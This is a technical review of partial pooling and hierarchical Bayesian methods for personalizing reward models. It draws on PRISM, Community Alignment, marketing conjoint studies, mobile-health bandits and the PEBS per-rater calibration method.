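Even unlimited answers from identified people leave one ambiguity. Suppose Hana's weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, and Luis's are 2 and 1. Luis may care twice as much about both, or may have the same tastes and answer more consistently. In the model

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \text{logistic}(s_u\,\beta_u\cdot x)$$

doubling a person's consistency, $s_u$, has exactly the same effect as doubling all of their weights, $\beta_u$. Asking Luis the same questions again cannot separate the two.

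The variance of $p$ has the same ambiguity. If half of a population chooses A 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, the variance is above zero even though everyone tends to prefer A.

A person's consistency scales all their weights equally, so it doesn't change the ratios between them. If Hana cared more about accuracy than brevity and Luis cared more about brevity, a difference in consistency couldn't explain it. If people differed only in consistency, their weights would all be multiples of the same list, and a feature with an average weight of zero would have no variance in the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A large variance around an average near zero is therefore evidence that people have different tastes.

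Opposite preferences are also easy to recognize. Using Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a version of their model in which users could differ only by a multiplier on one shared set of weights. A larger positive multiplier could mean stronger tastes or greater consistency, but a negative one reverses every preference. Only 13 of 1,000 fitted multipliers were negative, although the penalty on individual deviations would have made negative values less likely.

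Choice modellers call differences in consistency *scale heterogeneity* and disagree about whether anyone can measure it. In 2010, Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and Wasi proposed a model with separate random terms for scale and tastes, which often fitted better than an ordinary mixed logit. Hess and Rose argued in 2012 that such models cannot separate the two, and that the better fit comes from a more flexible distribution of weights. Choices depend only on the product of scale and taste, which supports Hess and Rose's argument.

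An extra assumption makes it possible to separate differences in taste from differences in consistency. The usual one is that everyone is equally consistent, so every difference is a difference in taste. Another is that everyone gives some feature, such as accuracy, the same weight. Under this second assumption, Hana and Luis have identical tastes, because both give brevity half the weight of accuracy. That conclusion would be wrong if Luis actually cared more about both features than Hana does.

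Repeated questions can detect one kind of inconsistency, choosing at random some of the time. A person with weak preferences will still choose the better response almost every time if the difference is large enough, but someone who clicks at random on 10% of questions will get about 5% of even the easiest ones wrong.

The distinction hardly matters when choosing a response for one person, because multiplying all of that person's weights by a positive number doesn't change which response scores highest. It matters more when a developer averages rewards across people, because people who answer more consistently would then have more influence.

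### Designing the comparisons

A developer who wants to measure $\tau^2$ needs at least some people to answer more than once. Repeating an identical pair measures a person's noise most directly if the two answers are independent. If people remember their first choice and repeat it, the data will exaggerate lasting differences. Leaving time between repeats should reduce this problem, and swapping the responses' positions keeps a habit of choosing the left one from looking like a preference.

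Measuring a general taste, such as a preference for long answers, requires a person's choices on different pairs that each contrast a long answer with a short one. Repeating the same pair is not enough, because the person may choose the long answer both times for a joke in it.

**How many answers should each person give?** For ratings, and approximately for close comparisons, the answer depends on the half-weight count, $k$. If $T$ answers are divided equally among many people who give $n$ each, the method-of-moments estimate has a sampling variance of about

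$$\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}^2) \approx \frac{2}{T}\left(n\tau^4 + 2\tau^2\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{n-1}\right)$$

With one answer per person, the last term is infinite, which is the identification problem again. The variance is lowest when $n = k + 1$. The table shows the result for 3,200 close comparisons with $\tau = 0.5$, so the true $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and $k$ is 16.

| People | Answers each | Standard error of $\tau^2$ |
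|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | Not identified |
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 64 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 200 | 0.10 |

Moderate numbers of answers from a few hundred people work best for revealing differences between people. Two answers each provide little evidence about any one person, and 16 people are too few to represent a population. The median numbers of answers per person in PRISM (19) and Community Alignment (67) look about right, but most comparisons don't test any given taste. Sustainability, for example, is a feature in 13% of Community Alignment's pairs, so getting 17 useful answers about it requires about 130 comparisons. Estimating each person's taste accurately also takes more answers than estimating the variance in taste across people.

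The best design has different people judge the same pairs and collects several answers from each person. A response may be better than its features suggest, and if only one person judges it, that extra quality is easy to mistake for the person's taste. With ten judges, the model can estimate what they all like about the response and treat only the rest as personal. Each person needs to give several answers because a single shared question would show how often people disagree with each other, but not how often they would disagree with themselves.

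A comparison between two responses can reveal a person's preference about an attribute only if the responses differ in that attribute. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one, but their choices cannot reveal this difference if both candidate replies are secular.

When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief. Prompting the model for diverse values, as they did for the Community Alignment dataset, raised the share to 60%.

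They then trained language models on choices by an AI judge that consistently favoured a particular value. With PRISM's original responses, the trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about the judge's preference. With the more diverse responses, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. Since the judge followed the same rule throughout, the difference came from the responses.

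Divisive pairs are good for estimating how much people's weights vary, but they overstate how often people disagree in ordinary use. To find out how much that variation matters, a developer also needs a sample of ordinary prompts and responses.

### When people write their own prompts

In PRISM, participants judged only responses to prompts they had written. This makes the data more realistic but personal taste harder to identify. Suppose Hana asks only for recipes and chooses short answers, while Luis asks only about philosophy and chooses long ones. They may have different tastes, or everyone may want short recipes and long discussions of philosophy, and more choices from each of them on the same topics would not show which is true.

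A model that ignores the topic would treat the whole difference as personal and overestimate $\tau^2$, while one that uses the topic could attribute real differences in taste to the prompts and underestimate it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with PRISM participants, points out that training on everyone's data can have some of the effects of personalization because people with different preferences tend to write different prompts.

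Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users to test their method. If each user had judged only responses written for that user, a single shared reward could have predicted the choices by detecting whom each response was written for. They therefore had all the users judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs, and no shared reward can reproduce that disagreement. In PRISM, users did not judge the same responses, so the lack of a reliable benefit from individual rewards there is harder to interpret.

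Overlap in the topics people raise helps somewhat, because an analyst can compare people within a topic if the model represents the topics well enough. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. Characteristics such as age and birthplace had some effect on which topics people raised, but every topic included prompts from people with varied backgrounds.

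In PRISM, people's first ratings determined which model wrote the responses they saw later in the conversation. This breaks the assumption that people's tastes are unrelated to the options they see. The later responses were also more alike and received more similar scores, so they probably reveal less about individual taste.

The shared prompts in Community Alignment reduce these problems. A developer could include a small set of shared questions, repeat a few of them later, and still collect most of the data from people's own conversations.

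## How well has partial pooling predicted choices outside reward modelling?

Marketing researchers have fitted hierarchical models to individual consumers since the 1990s, and Liu and Zhang describe this as the dominant approach in their field. Tests usually compare these models with complete pooling, no pooling or both. Partial pooling has generally predicted better than either, sometimes by a wide margin.

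### Short questionnaires and purchase histories

In a conjoint survey of people's tastes in products, fitting a separate least-squares model to each person requires more ratings per person than there are attributes. A complicated product therefore needs a long questionnaire, which fewer people will answer and which may distort their answers.

In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) randomly deleted some of each person's ratings and fitted a hierarchical model to the rest. The model still recovered individual tastes when people had too few ratings left for separate fits. Lindley and Smith's formula for several tastes shows why. A separate fit requires inverting the matrix $X^{\top}X$, which has no inverse when a person has given too few ratings. Partial pooling adds $\Sigma^{-1}$ to this matrix, and the sum always has an inverse.

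Lenk and colleagues also worked out how to split a fixed budget between recruiting more people and asking each person more questions. If everyone rates the same products, the best design uses more people and fewer questions each when tastes vary a lot compared with the noise. This agrees with the rule that $k + 1$ answers per person are best for measuring $\tau^2$, since $k$ is small when people differ greatly. The analysis assumes that people answer long questionnaires as carefully as short ones. If they don't, the case for short ones is stronger.

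Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby put a money value on individual estimates in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (1996). They fitted a hierarchical model to households' supermarket purchases, used it to choose a coupon for each household, and calculated the effect on revenue. Even with a fairly short purchase history, the gain was 2.5 times that from sending every household the same coupon. With a single observed purchase, it was 1.5 times. These figures come from the fitted model, not from a live campaign.

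### A bell curve or a few types of people?

Hierarchical Bayes usually assumes that tastes follow a single bell curve. The main alternative in marketing is a *finite mixture*, which assumes that the population consists of a few types of people. The analyst estimates each type's weights and the probability that a person belongs to each type, then uses those probabilities to average the types' weights into an estimate for that person. This is also partial pooling, but toward several centres instead of one.

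Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, compared hierarchical Bayes with finite mixture models on simulated consumers, whose true tastes they knew. In each dataset, 150 consumers rated 18 or 27 products that varied in six attributes. In 128 of the datasets, the consumers formed two or three clusters, with some variation inside each. Neither model's assumptions were right for these datasets, because hierarchical Bayes allowed for only one cluster and the finite mixture allowed for no variation within a cluster.

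The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in a consumer's weights. The true weights had a standard deviation of about 1.13.

| Method | All 128 datasets | Noise is 5% of the variance in ratings | Noise is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| No pooling | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Finite mixture | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

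When ratings were noisy, fitting each consumer separately gave slightly worse predictions than ignoring the differences between consumers, even though the separate fits looked best on the ratings used to fit them. A correct model would have explained about 65% of the variance in ratings when noise made up the other 35%. Hierarchical Bayes explained 68% and the separate fits explained 81%, so much of the separate fits' apparent success came from fitting noise.

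Another 16 datasets had only one cluster, so consumers differed much less. On these datasets, complete pooling had an error of 0.27 and no pooling 0.46. A version of hierarchical Bayes with a slightly heavier-tailed curve had an error of 0.21, so partial pooling helped even when people were fairly similar.

Overall, the difference between hierarchical Bayes and the finite mixture was not statistically significant. Hierarchical Bayes did slightly better with little noise, and the finite mixture did better when the ratings were noisy or the clusters were far apart. Andrews and colleagues could not explain why noise hurt hierarchical Bayes more. It may be because, under the shrinkage formula, noisier ratings shift weight from the person's own data to the population distribution, so a wrong assumption about that distribution's shape does more damage.

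The finite mixture estimates each person's weights as an average of the types' weights, so no one's estimate can be more extreme than the most extreme type. The true weights had an average range of 3.2, compared with 2.9 for the hierarchical Bayes estimates and 2.0 for the finite mixture's.

### A pretrained model and the yogurt shoppers

Liu and Zhang studied real yogurt purchases by 98 consumers, who chose repeatedly among four brands. They held out each person's last three purchases and predicted them from the earlier ones. Complete pooling predicted 47.6% of the held-out choices correctly, and hierarchical Bayes predicted 74.5%. These shoppers had strong and lasting preferences, which a single set of weights could not represent.

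Liu and Zhang then tried TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial prediction tasks. It reads a table of past cases and predicts new ones without changing its parameters. When the table included a column identifying the shopper, TabPFN predicted 77.2% of the choices correctly. It took about 4 seconds, compared with 70 for hierarchical Bayes, which uses MCMC. Without any information about who made each purchase, the best version of TabPFN predicted only 48.3% correctly.

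The comparison depends on how many purchases a person had made:

| Purchases on record | Consumers | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| 21–40 | 21 | 88.9% | 93.7% |
| More than 40 | 13 | 94.9% | 92.3% |

Liu and Zhang suggest that the normal prior distorts the estimates for atypical consumers, and that this matters most at 10 to 40 purchases. This is plausible because with fewer purchases, any method has little evidence of unusual tastes, and with more, a person's own data outweigh the prior.

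However, the results don't show that the bell curve caused the weaker predictions. Liu and Zhang also fitted two hierarchical models with more flexible population distributions, one using a mixture of bell curves and the other a Dirichlet process, which let the data determine the number of groups. Both predicted 73.5% of choices correctly, slightly worse than the single bell curve. Perhaps 98 people were too few to estimate a more complicated shape. But TabPFN may also have predicted better for reasons unrelated to the prior, since it can represent patterns that a weighted sum of attributes cannot, such as a shopper who buys whichever brand is cheapest. The best-performing version also had an extra column ranking the four prices.

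The overall advantage was also small, since the difference between 77.2% and 74.5% is eight choices out of 294. Five of the 98 consumers accounted for about 91% of the difference in log-likelihood, which measures how much probability each method gave to the choices people made. Liu and Zhang tried 37 versions of TabPFN and identified the best by its performance on the held-out purchases, which probably overstates somewhat how well it predicts.

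TabPFN was weak on short histories. Its training tasks didn't involve yogurt, so it had no prior information about what yogurt shoppers tend to like. When Liu and Zhang trained an earlier version further on the whole panel's choices, its accuracy for people with 5 to 10 purchases rose from 52.7% to 64.5%, just above hierarchical Bayes. Like estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, this extra training provided information about the population that the model could use when a person's own record was short.

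### The starting estimate for a person without data

Before a newcomer has made any choices, the estimate of their tastes is the population mean, $\mu$. If the analyst knows some of the newcomer's characteristics, $z$, such as age and income, the estimate can be $\mu + \Delta z$, where the matrix $\Delta$ describes how average tastes change with those characteristics.

To predict a newcomer's choice, the analyst should average the choice probabilities over the range of tastes the newcomer might have. In the earlier example with a $\tau$ of 2, this gives a 60% chance of choosing a long answer, rather than the 66% for someone with exactly average tastes.

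Partial pooling requires choices from other people, which a new product doesn't have. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested whether a language model could supply the starting estimate instead. They gave it a description of the task and asked it for quantities in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They converted the answers into weights for a choice model and used those weights as the mean of a bell-curve prior, which they updated in the usual way as the person made choices.

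The researchers tested their method on 100 users from each of seven datasets. The table compares it with an uninformed prior centred on zero and with a hierarchical prior fitted to all the other people in the dataset. The figures are how often each correctly predicted a person's choice before any of that person's choices were used. "Profile" means that the method also used personal characteristics.

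| Choice | Uninformed | Language model | Language model + profile | Hierarchical | Hierarchical + profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
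| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Average | 36.0% | 52.3% | 55.0% | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The language model's prior beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, but the uninformed prior is a weak baseline. It did worse than random guessing on the two travel datasets, because averaging over weights centred on zero favours options with extreme attribute values. The hierarchical prior was clearly better than the language model's prior on every dataset except beer.

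Personal characteristics helped mainly when they were closely related to the choice. The London profiles included whether the person had a driving licence and a car in the household, and the beer profiles included how often the person bought beer. The credit card profiles, which had only age, gender and income, added almost nothing to the hierarchical prior and made the language model's predictions significantly worse.

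The next table shows the hierarchical prior's lead over the language model's prior, in percentage points, before any choices and after the largest number of choices available for every test user. In this comparison, only the language model had the profile. For the last column, Arcanjo and colleagues kept the language model's mean but replaced its covariance matrix with the hierarchical one.

| Choice | Lead before any choices | Choices then seen | Lead afterwards | Lead afterwards, same covariance |
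|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 6.0 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| London trips | 9.2 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Cars, United States | 11.7 | 12 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Cars, China | 6.9 | 12 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 12.3 | 3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Beer | −2.1 | 5 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| Credit cards | 11.4 | 11 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

The gap usually narrowed as people's own choices began to outweigh the prior. Much of the remaining gap came from the difference between the covariance matrices. Before people had made any choices, swapping the matrices changed the language model's accuracy by at most two points, so the hierarchical prior's early lead came from its better mean. Once people had made some choices, the hierarchical matrix helped because it specifies which tastes vary most and which go together, so each choice can improve several estimates at once. The language model's prior treated all tastes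 as equally variable and unrelated.

The language model's own uncertainty estimates did not solve this problem. In the Swiss travel data, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen its ranges about 16-fold before predictions adapted to new choices as quickly as they did under a prior with a fixed standard deviation. In the simple formula for ratings, a $\tau$ that is 16 times too small makes the half-weight count 256 times too large, so a person's own choices barely affect the estimate.

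Using the language model to predict choices directly, even with the person's earlier choices in its prompt, was never significantly more accurate than using the updated prior, and on some datasets it was as much as 17 points less accurate.

Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people a company would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. They fitted the hierarchical model to random surveys of between 2 and 400 people and found the survey size at which it had a lower log-loss than the language model, with both using profiles. Log-loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a method gave to the option the person chose. The survey size needed ranged from about 6 people for Chinese car buyers to 38 for beer drinkers.

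By accuracy, the language model's prior was worth even less, equivalent to surveying at most about six people on every dataset except beer. The two measures differ because log-loss penalizes overconfidence, and a hierarchical model fitted to a handful of people may rank the options well but give far too much probability to the top-ranked option. This also explains why, for Chinese car buyers, the language model's prior beat surveys of fewer than six people despite having a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior.

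The numbers are small because a population mean is easy to estimate. With 25 people, the standard error of the mean is a fifth of the standard deviation of their separate estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues checked this by giving both methods the survey's covariance matrix, so the methods differed only in their means. With 25 or more people, the survey's mean matched or beat the language model's on log-loss in every dataset.

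Beer was an exception on accuracy, where the language model did as well as a hierarchical model fitted to about 65 people. The hierarchical model had to learn from the survey how each characteristic affects tastes, which probably takes more people than estimating an average. The language model could infer without any survey that someone who never buys beer is likely to choose nothing.

Arcanjo and colleagues mainly used a model with 32 billion parameters, and seven other models with up to 31 billion mostly had similar accuracy. A frontier model might be more accurate, but the alternative would still be a survey of a few dozen people, which most companies could afford.

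### Learning how much to pool during use

The marketing studies fit their models to data that someone has already collected. An app must make decisions while it is still learning about its users, and its decisions affect what it learns. Tomkins and colleagues designed IntelligentPooling for this situation. Their app can suggest a short walk up to five times a day, and the reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next half hour:

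$$\text{reward} = \phi(s, a)\cdot(w_{\text{pop}} + u_i) + \text{error}$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists features of the situation $s$ and the action $a$, $w_{\text{pop}}$ contains the population's weights, and $u_i$ is person $i$'s deviation from them. The app chooses by *Thompson sampling*, sending a suggestion with probability equal to the current probability that sending is better. It therefore experiments more with people whose responses are still uncertain.

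Tomkins and colleagues tested IntelligentPooling, a partial pooling method, in 50 simulated trials of 32 people each, using data from an earlier study to make them realistic. They measured *regret*, the reward lost by not taking the best action. Complete pooling did very well when everyone responded alike but badly when people differed. Using a separate model for each person, with no pooling, allowed adaptation to individuals but learning was slow. IntelligentPooling adapted in both cases, and its regret averaged 26% below that of Gang of Bandits, an existing method that needs to know in advance which users are similar.

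One simulation had two groups of users. The best policy was to suggest a walk in 75% of the first group's situations and 25% of the second group's. The table shows what each method did.

| Method | Walks suggested to first group | Walks suggested to second group |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 75% | 25% |
| Complete pooling | 49% | 46% |
| No pooling | 65% | 49% |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |

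Complete pooling hardly distinguished the groups. The no-pooling method came closest to the best policy for the first group but was furthest from it for the second. IntelligentPooling separated the groups about as well as Gang of Bandits, but did not require data on which people were similar.

The method can also allow for responses that change over time. Tomkins and colleagues added a term for how long a person had been in the study, then simulated users who grew tired of the messages. In their tenth week, when walking suggestions had become counterproductive, the first users to join still received them 30% of the time, compared with 6% for the last to join, because by then the app had learned from the earlier participants.

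The real trial was much smaller. Ten people with high blood pressure used the method for up to 90 days, starting with data from ten earlier participants. The app could have made 450 decisions for each person but was able to make only about 100, because the rest of the time the person had recently been active or received a message, or their phone or watch was out of contact. With so little data, Tomkins and colleagues let people differ only in their usual number of steps and their response to suggestions.

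They then used the trial's data to compare the three kinds of estimate. Without pooling, the estimates barely moved from their starting values. IntelligentPooling's estimates moved faster and differed between people, showing a positive response to suggestions for some and a negative response for others. *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same trial, found that the method's decisions tended to differ more from those of complete pooling for people who had supplied more data. The correlation was 0.56, but with ten people this is weak evidence.

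The trial showed that the method can run in a working app, but it could not show that partial pooling made anyone healthier, because no participants used another method. People took more steps after receiving a suggestion than at other times, but the app chose when to send suggestions, so its timing may explain part of the difference.

### Few attributes and repeated choices

Partial pooling will probably improve reward models less than it improved predictions of the yogurt shoppers' choices. Liu and Zhang described each yogurt with only five numbers: three to identify the brand, one for price and one for whether a newspaper had advertised it. Every purchase was a choice among the same four brands, so each purchase added evidence about the same few tastes.

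Language model responses have no such list of attributes. A typical pair differs in about four of the 32 features that Movva and colleagues found. If the features were equally common, a PRISM participant with 19 comparisons would have tested each one only two or three times. With a $\tau$ of 0.5, the estimate for each feature would give the person's own data a weight of about 0.13.

People's tastes in answers may also be less stable than their tastes in products. A shopper who likes one brand of yogurt this week will probably like it next week, but the length of answer a person wants may change with the topic. A model whose features don't include the topic will treat such changes as noise.

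In ordinary choice data, the amount that a person's own past choices improve predictions varies greatly. In Arcanjo and colleagues' beer data, five choices per person raised the hierarchical model's accuracy from 46% to 78%. Many of the differences between people may have been easy to detect in that data, since they could always choose to buy nothing. For Chinese car buyers, the model had to estimate 14 weights per person, and 12 choices each raised its accuracy only from 50% to 55%.

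## What does partial pooling gain when people use rating scales differently?

Two people can rank responses in the same order and still give them very different ratings. Suppose Aisha and Ben rate the same five responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Aisha gives them 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and Ben gives them 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A model that ignores who gave each rating would predict 20 for the worst response and 80 for the best, which matches neither person's ratings.

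Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe each person's scale use with a "shifter", which raises or lowers all of that person's ratings, and a "stretcher", which sets how much of the scale the person uses. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, had already built both into a hierarchical model of a customer satisfaction survey. The adjusted ratings matched what customers bought more closely than the raw ratings did.

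Two numbers per person are enough only if a straight line can convert one person's ratings into another's. The conversion does seem roughly linear. Benjamin and colleagues found nearly linear relationships between different groups' answers, and Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that most people use response scales almost linearly.

### A line for each rater

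PEBS, which stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, applies the same idea to reward models. It leaves the reward model unchanged and converts its scores into the ratings that a particular person would give. Raj does this in four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everybody's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts their ratings from the model's scores: $\text{rating} = \alpha r + \beta + \text{error}$.
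3. Estimate how much the true slopes, $\alpha$, and offsets, $\beta$, vary between raters, using the method of moments.
4. Shrink each rater's slope and offset toward the population's values.

The last step uses the usual shrinkage weight, $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V)$, where $V$ is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate. Raj measures reward scores relative to each rater's average score, so the offset is simply the rater's average rating. The sampling variances are then

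$$V_\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\text{Var}(r)}, \qquad V_\beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

In PRISM, Raj estimated a between-person variance of 26.2 for slopes and 115.7 for offsets, with a noise standard deviation of 23.5 points. Suppose the population has a slope of 10 and an offset of 60, and the reward scores have a variance of 1. Aisha's own line has a slope of 4 and an offset of 50. The table shows her pooled estimates after 6 ratings (the fewest Raj allowed), 49 (about the PRISM average) and 144 (the most anyone gave). The last column gives her predicted rating of a response that scores one point above her average.

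| Ratings | Weight on own slope | Weight on own offset | Pooled slope | Pooled offset | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 8.7 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| 49 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 5.8 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| 144 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 55.1 |

The shared line would predict 70 and Aisha's own line 54. It takes about 5 ratings for her own offset to count as much as the population's, and about 21 for her slope, because slopes vary less between people relative to the noise.

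The formula probably shrinks Aisha's slope too much, because it assumes the same noise for everyone. If all her ratings lie between 40 and 60, their standard deviation cannot exceed 10, so her noise standard deviation must be far below 23.5. If it were 10, the weight on her own slope after six ratings would be 0.61 instead of 0.22. The formula therefore gives too little weight to the data of people who use little of the scale.

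### How much the predictions improved

Raj trained the shared 7-billion-parameter reward model on 26,876 comparisons from PRISM. It correctly predicted 64% of choices by people whose data it had not seen. Raj then fitted lines for 1,394 participants, repeatedly holding out a fifth of each person's ratings and predicting them from the rest. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error.

| Method | Error in points | Change from shared line |
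|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| Shared line | 25.52 | – |
| Separate lines | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Shrinkage gave the lowest error, but about four fifths of the improvement over the shared line came from fitting a separate line to each person. The average participant gave enough ratings for a separate line to work fairly well. Shrinkage still improved on the separate line for 77% of participants, usually by a small amount.

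An error of 23 points is large, and no calibration may be able to remove much of it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A line gives the same rating each time for the same reward score, so it cannot reproduce those answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the ratings that PRISM participants gave to nearly identical exchanges, and about 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points.

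Most of the gain from PEBS came from shrinking the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.5% on its own. Shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%, and shrinking both reduced it by 8.6%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores to make them uninformative, because estimating how high someone usually rates doesn't require a reward model. Only the slopes depend on the model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

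A high average rating in PRISM does not necessarily mean that a person rates generously, since participants wrote their own prompts and some may have received better responses. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were. The example for 0 on the scale was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. On these ratings, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7% compared with the shared line, so differences in what people saw cannot explain the whole benefit.

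In the PluriHarms result, shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse than the shared line, but shrinking both made them better. This is puzzling because the two corrections should help independently if the scores are centred on each rater's average. Perhaps the scores were not centred, in which case a rater's slope and offset depend on each other, and using one without the other can put the line in the wrong place.

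Even when everyone rates the same prompts, an offset can reflect a real difference of opinion, because some people consider more things harmful. Benjamin and colleagues warn that we cannot separate such differences from habits of scale use by looking at ratings alone, so they asked people questions with the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is. A developer who only wants to predict someone's next rating can ignore the distinction, but it matters when comparing people.

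### Would the gain last?

Randomly holding out ratings makes the task easier than it is in practice, because ratings from the same conversation can appear in both the training and test data. Raj therefore tried stricter tests on PRISM. Predicting each person's last 20% of ratings from the earlier ones gave a 7.6% improvement. Holding out whole conversations gave 5.9%, which is probably the better estimate of how much PEBS would improve predictions in a new conversation.

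Neither test covers a long period. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average. Benjamin and colleagues retested people after a median of seven weeks and estimated that nearly 90% of the variance in stretchers had persisted, but only about half of the variance in shifters had. Since most of the PEBS gain comes from offsets, which are shifters, a developer would probably need to update them regularly.

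In Raj's comparison, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did better than PEBS on the test with whole conversations held out, reducing the error by 8.1% against 5.9%. P-GenRM uses a language model to write a description of a user's preferences and a set of scoring criteria, then combines the resulting scores with scores based on similar users. However, it runs a language model several times to score each response, while PEBS needs only one multiplication and one addition after the shared model has produced its score. P-GenRM also pools by a fixed amount, giving the user's own scores and the similar users' scores equal weight however much data the user has supplied.

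PEBS improved predictions on both PRISM and PluriHarms with three different reward models, so the gain does not depend on one particular model. It failed in a separate experiment on HelpSteer2, which does not identify individual raters. Raj treated the dataset's five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters and trained several language models to predict coherence. The table shows how much PEBS reduced the error in coherence scores.

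| Language model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20%, not clearly different from zero |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% |

For Llama-3-8B, the error nearly tripled. When Raj trained the same four models on verbosity, PEBS improved the coherence predictions by 42% to 43% for all four but made the verbosity predictions worse. The problem therefore seems to arise in whichever attribute the model was trained to predict, not in every use of certain models. The coherence scores from Llama and Yi were close together, which would make it hard to fit a reliable slope, although Raj does not claim this caused the failure. The experiment involved no individual people, so it is weak evidence about how PEBS would work on real raters. It does suggest checking that a reward model's scores vary enough before fitting lines to them.

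### How many ratings does a person need?

Raj also limited the number of ratings available for each PRISM participant. PEBS did worse than the shared line at around 3 ratings and better from 5 onward, while separate lines needed 20 ratings to match the shared line. Raj recommends using the shared line until a person has given at least 5 ratings.

The poor result at 3 ratings is surprising because the correct shrinkage weight already accounts for the trade-off between bias and variance, which Raj gives as the cause. Partial pooling does worse on average than complete pooling only if the weight on a person's own data is more than twice the correct one. A likely explanation is that, with so few ratings, the formula underestimated the noise in some people's lines and gave those lines too much weight.

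Across the full dataset, PEBS predicted ratings better than the shared line for 1,002 participants (71.9%) and worse for 392 (28.1%). The results varied most among people with few ratings. For some of the 392, the worse predictions may be due to chance in which ratings were held out. Others may have unusual rating habits that shrinkage partly removed from their estimates.

Demographic information would be a poor substitute for individual ratings. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, could predict people's slopes and offsets. After correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offsets remained, and gender explained less than 2% of the variance in offsets. Kaiser and Lepinteur likewise found that individual differences in scale use were mostly unrelated to observable characteristics. Benjamin and colleagues did find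 differences between demographic groups, but these were small compared with the differences within groups.

In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. These figures are low partly because most of the variance came from the prompts, which ranged from harmless to extremely dangerous. Still, they give a developer little reason to expect these traits to predict how someone uses a rating scale.

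### Better ratings, same order

PEBS can make someone's predicted ratings more accurate without changing which response it predicts they will prefer. If the reward model scores response A above response B, then for any positive slope

$$\alpha r_A + \beta > \alpha r_B + \beta$$

The predicted order is therefore the same for every rater with a positive slope. In PRISM, pair accuracy was 0.6834 with both the shared line and PEBS. One of the 1,394 participants had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, which would reverse the order of that person's predictions, but this did not affect the reported accuracy.

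This is a serious limitation for personalization. If the shared model scores long answers above short ones, PEBS will predict that everyone with a positive slope prefers long answers, including people who have consistently chosen short ones. It can learn that such a person's ratings hardly follow the shared model's scores, but not that the person prefers short answers.

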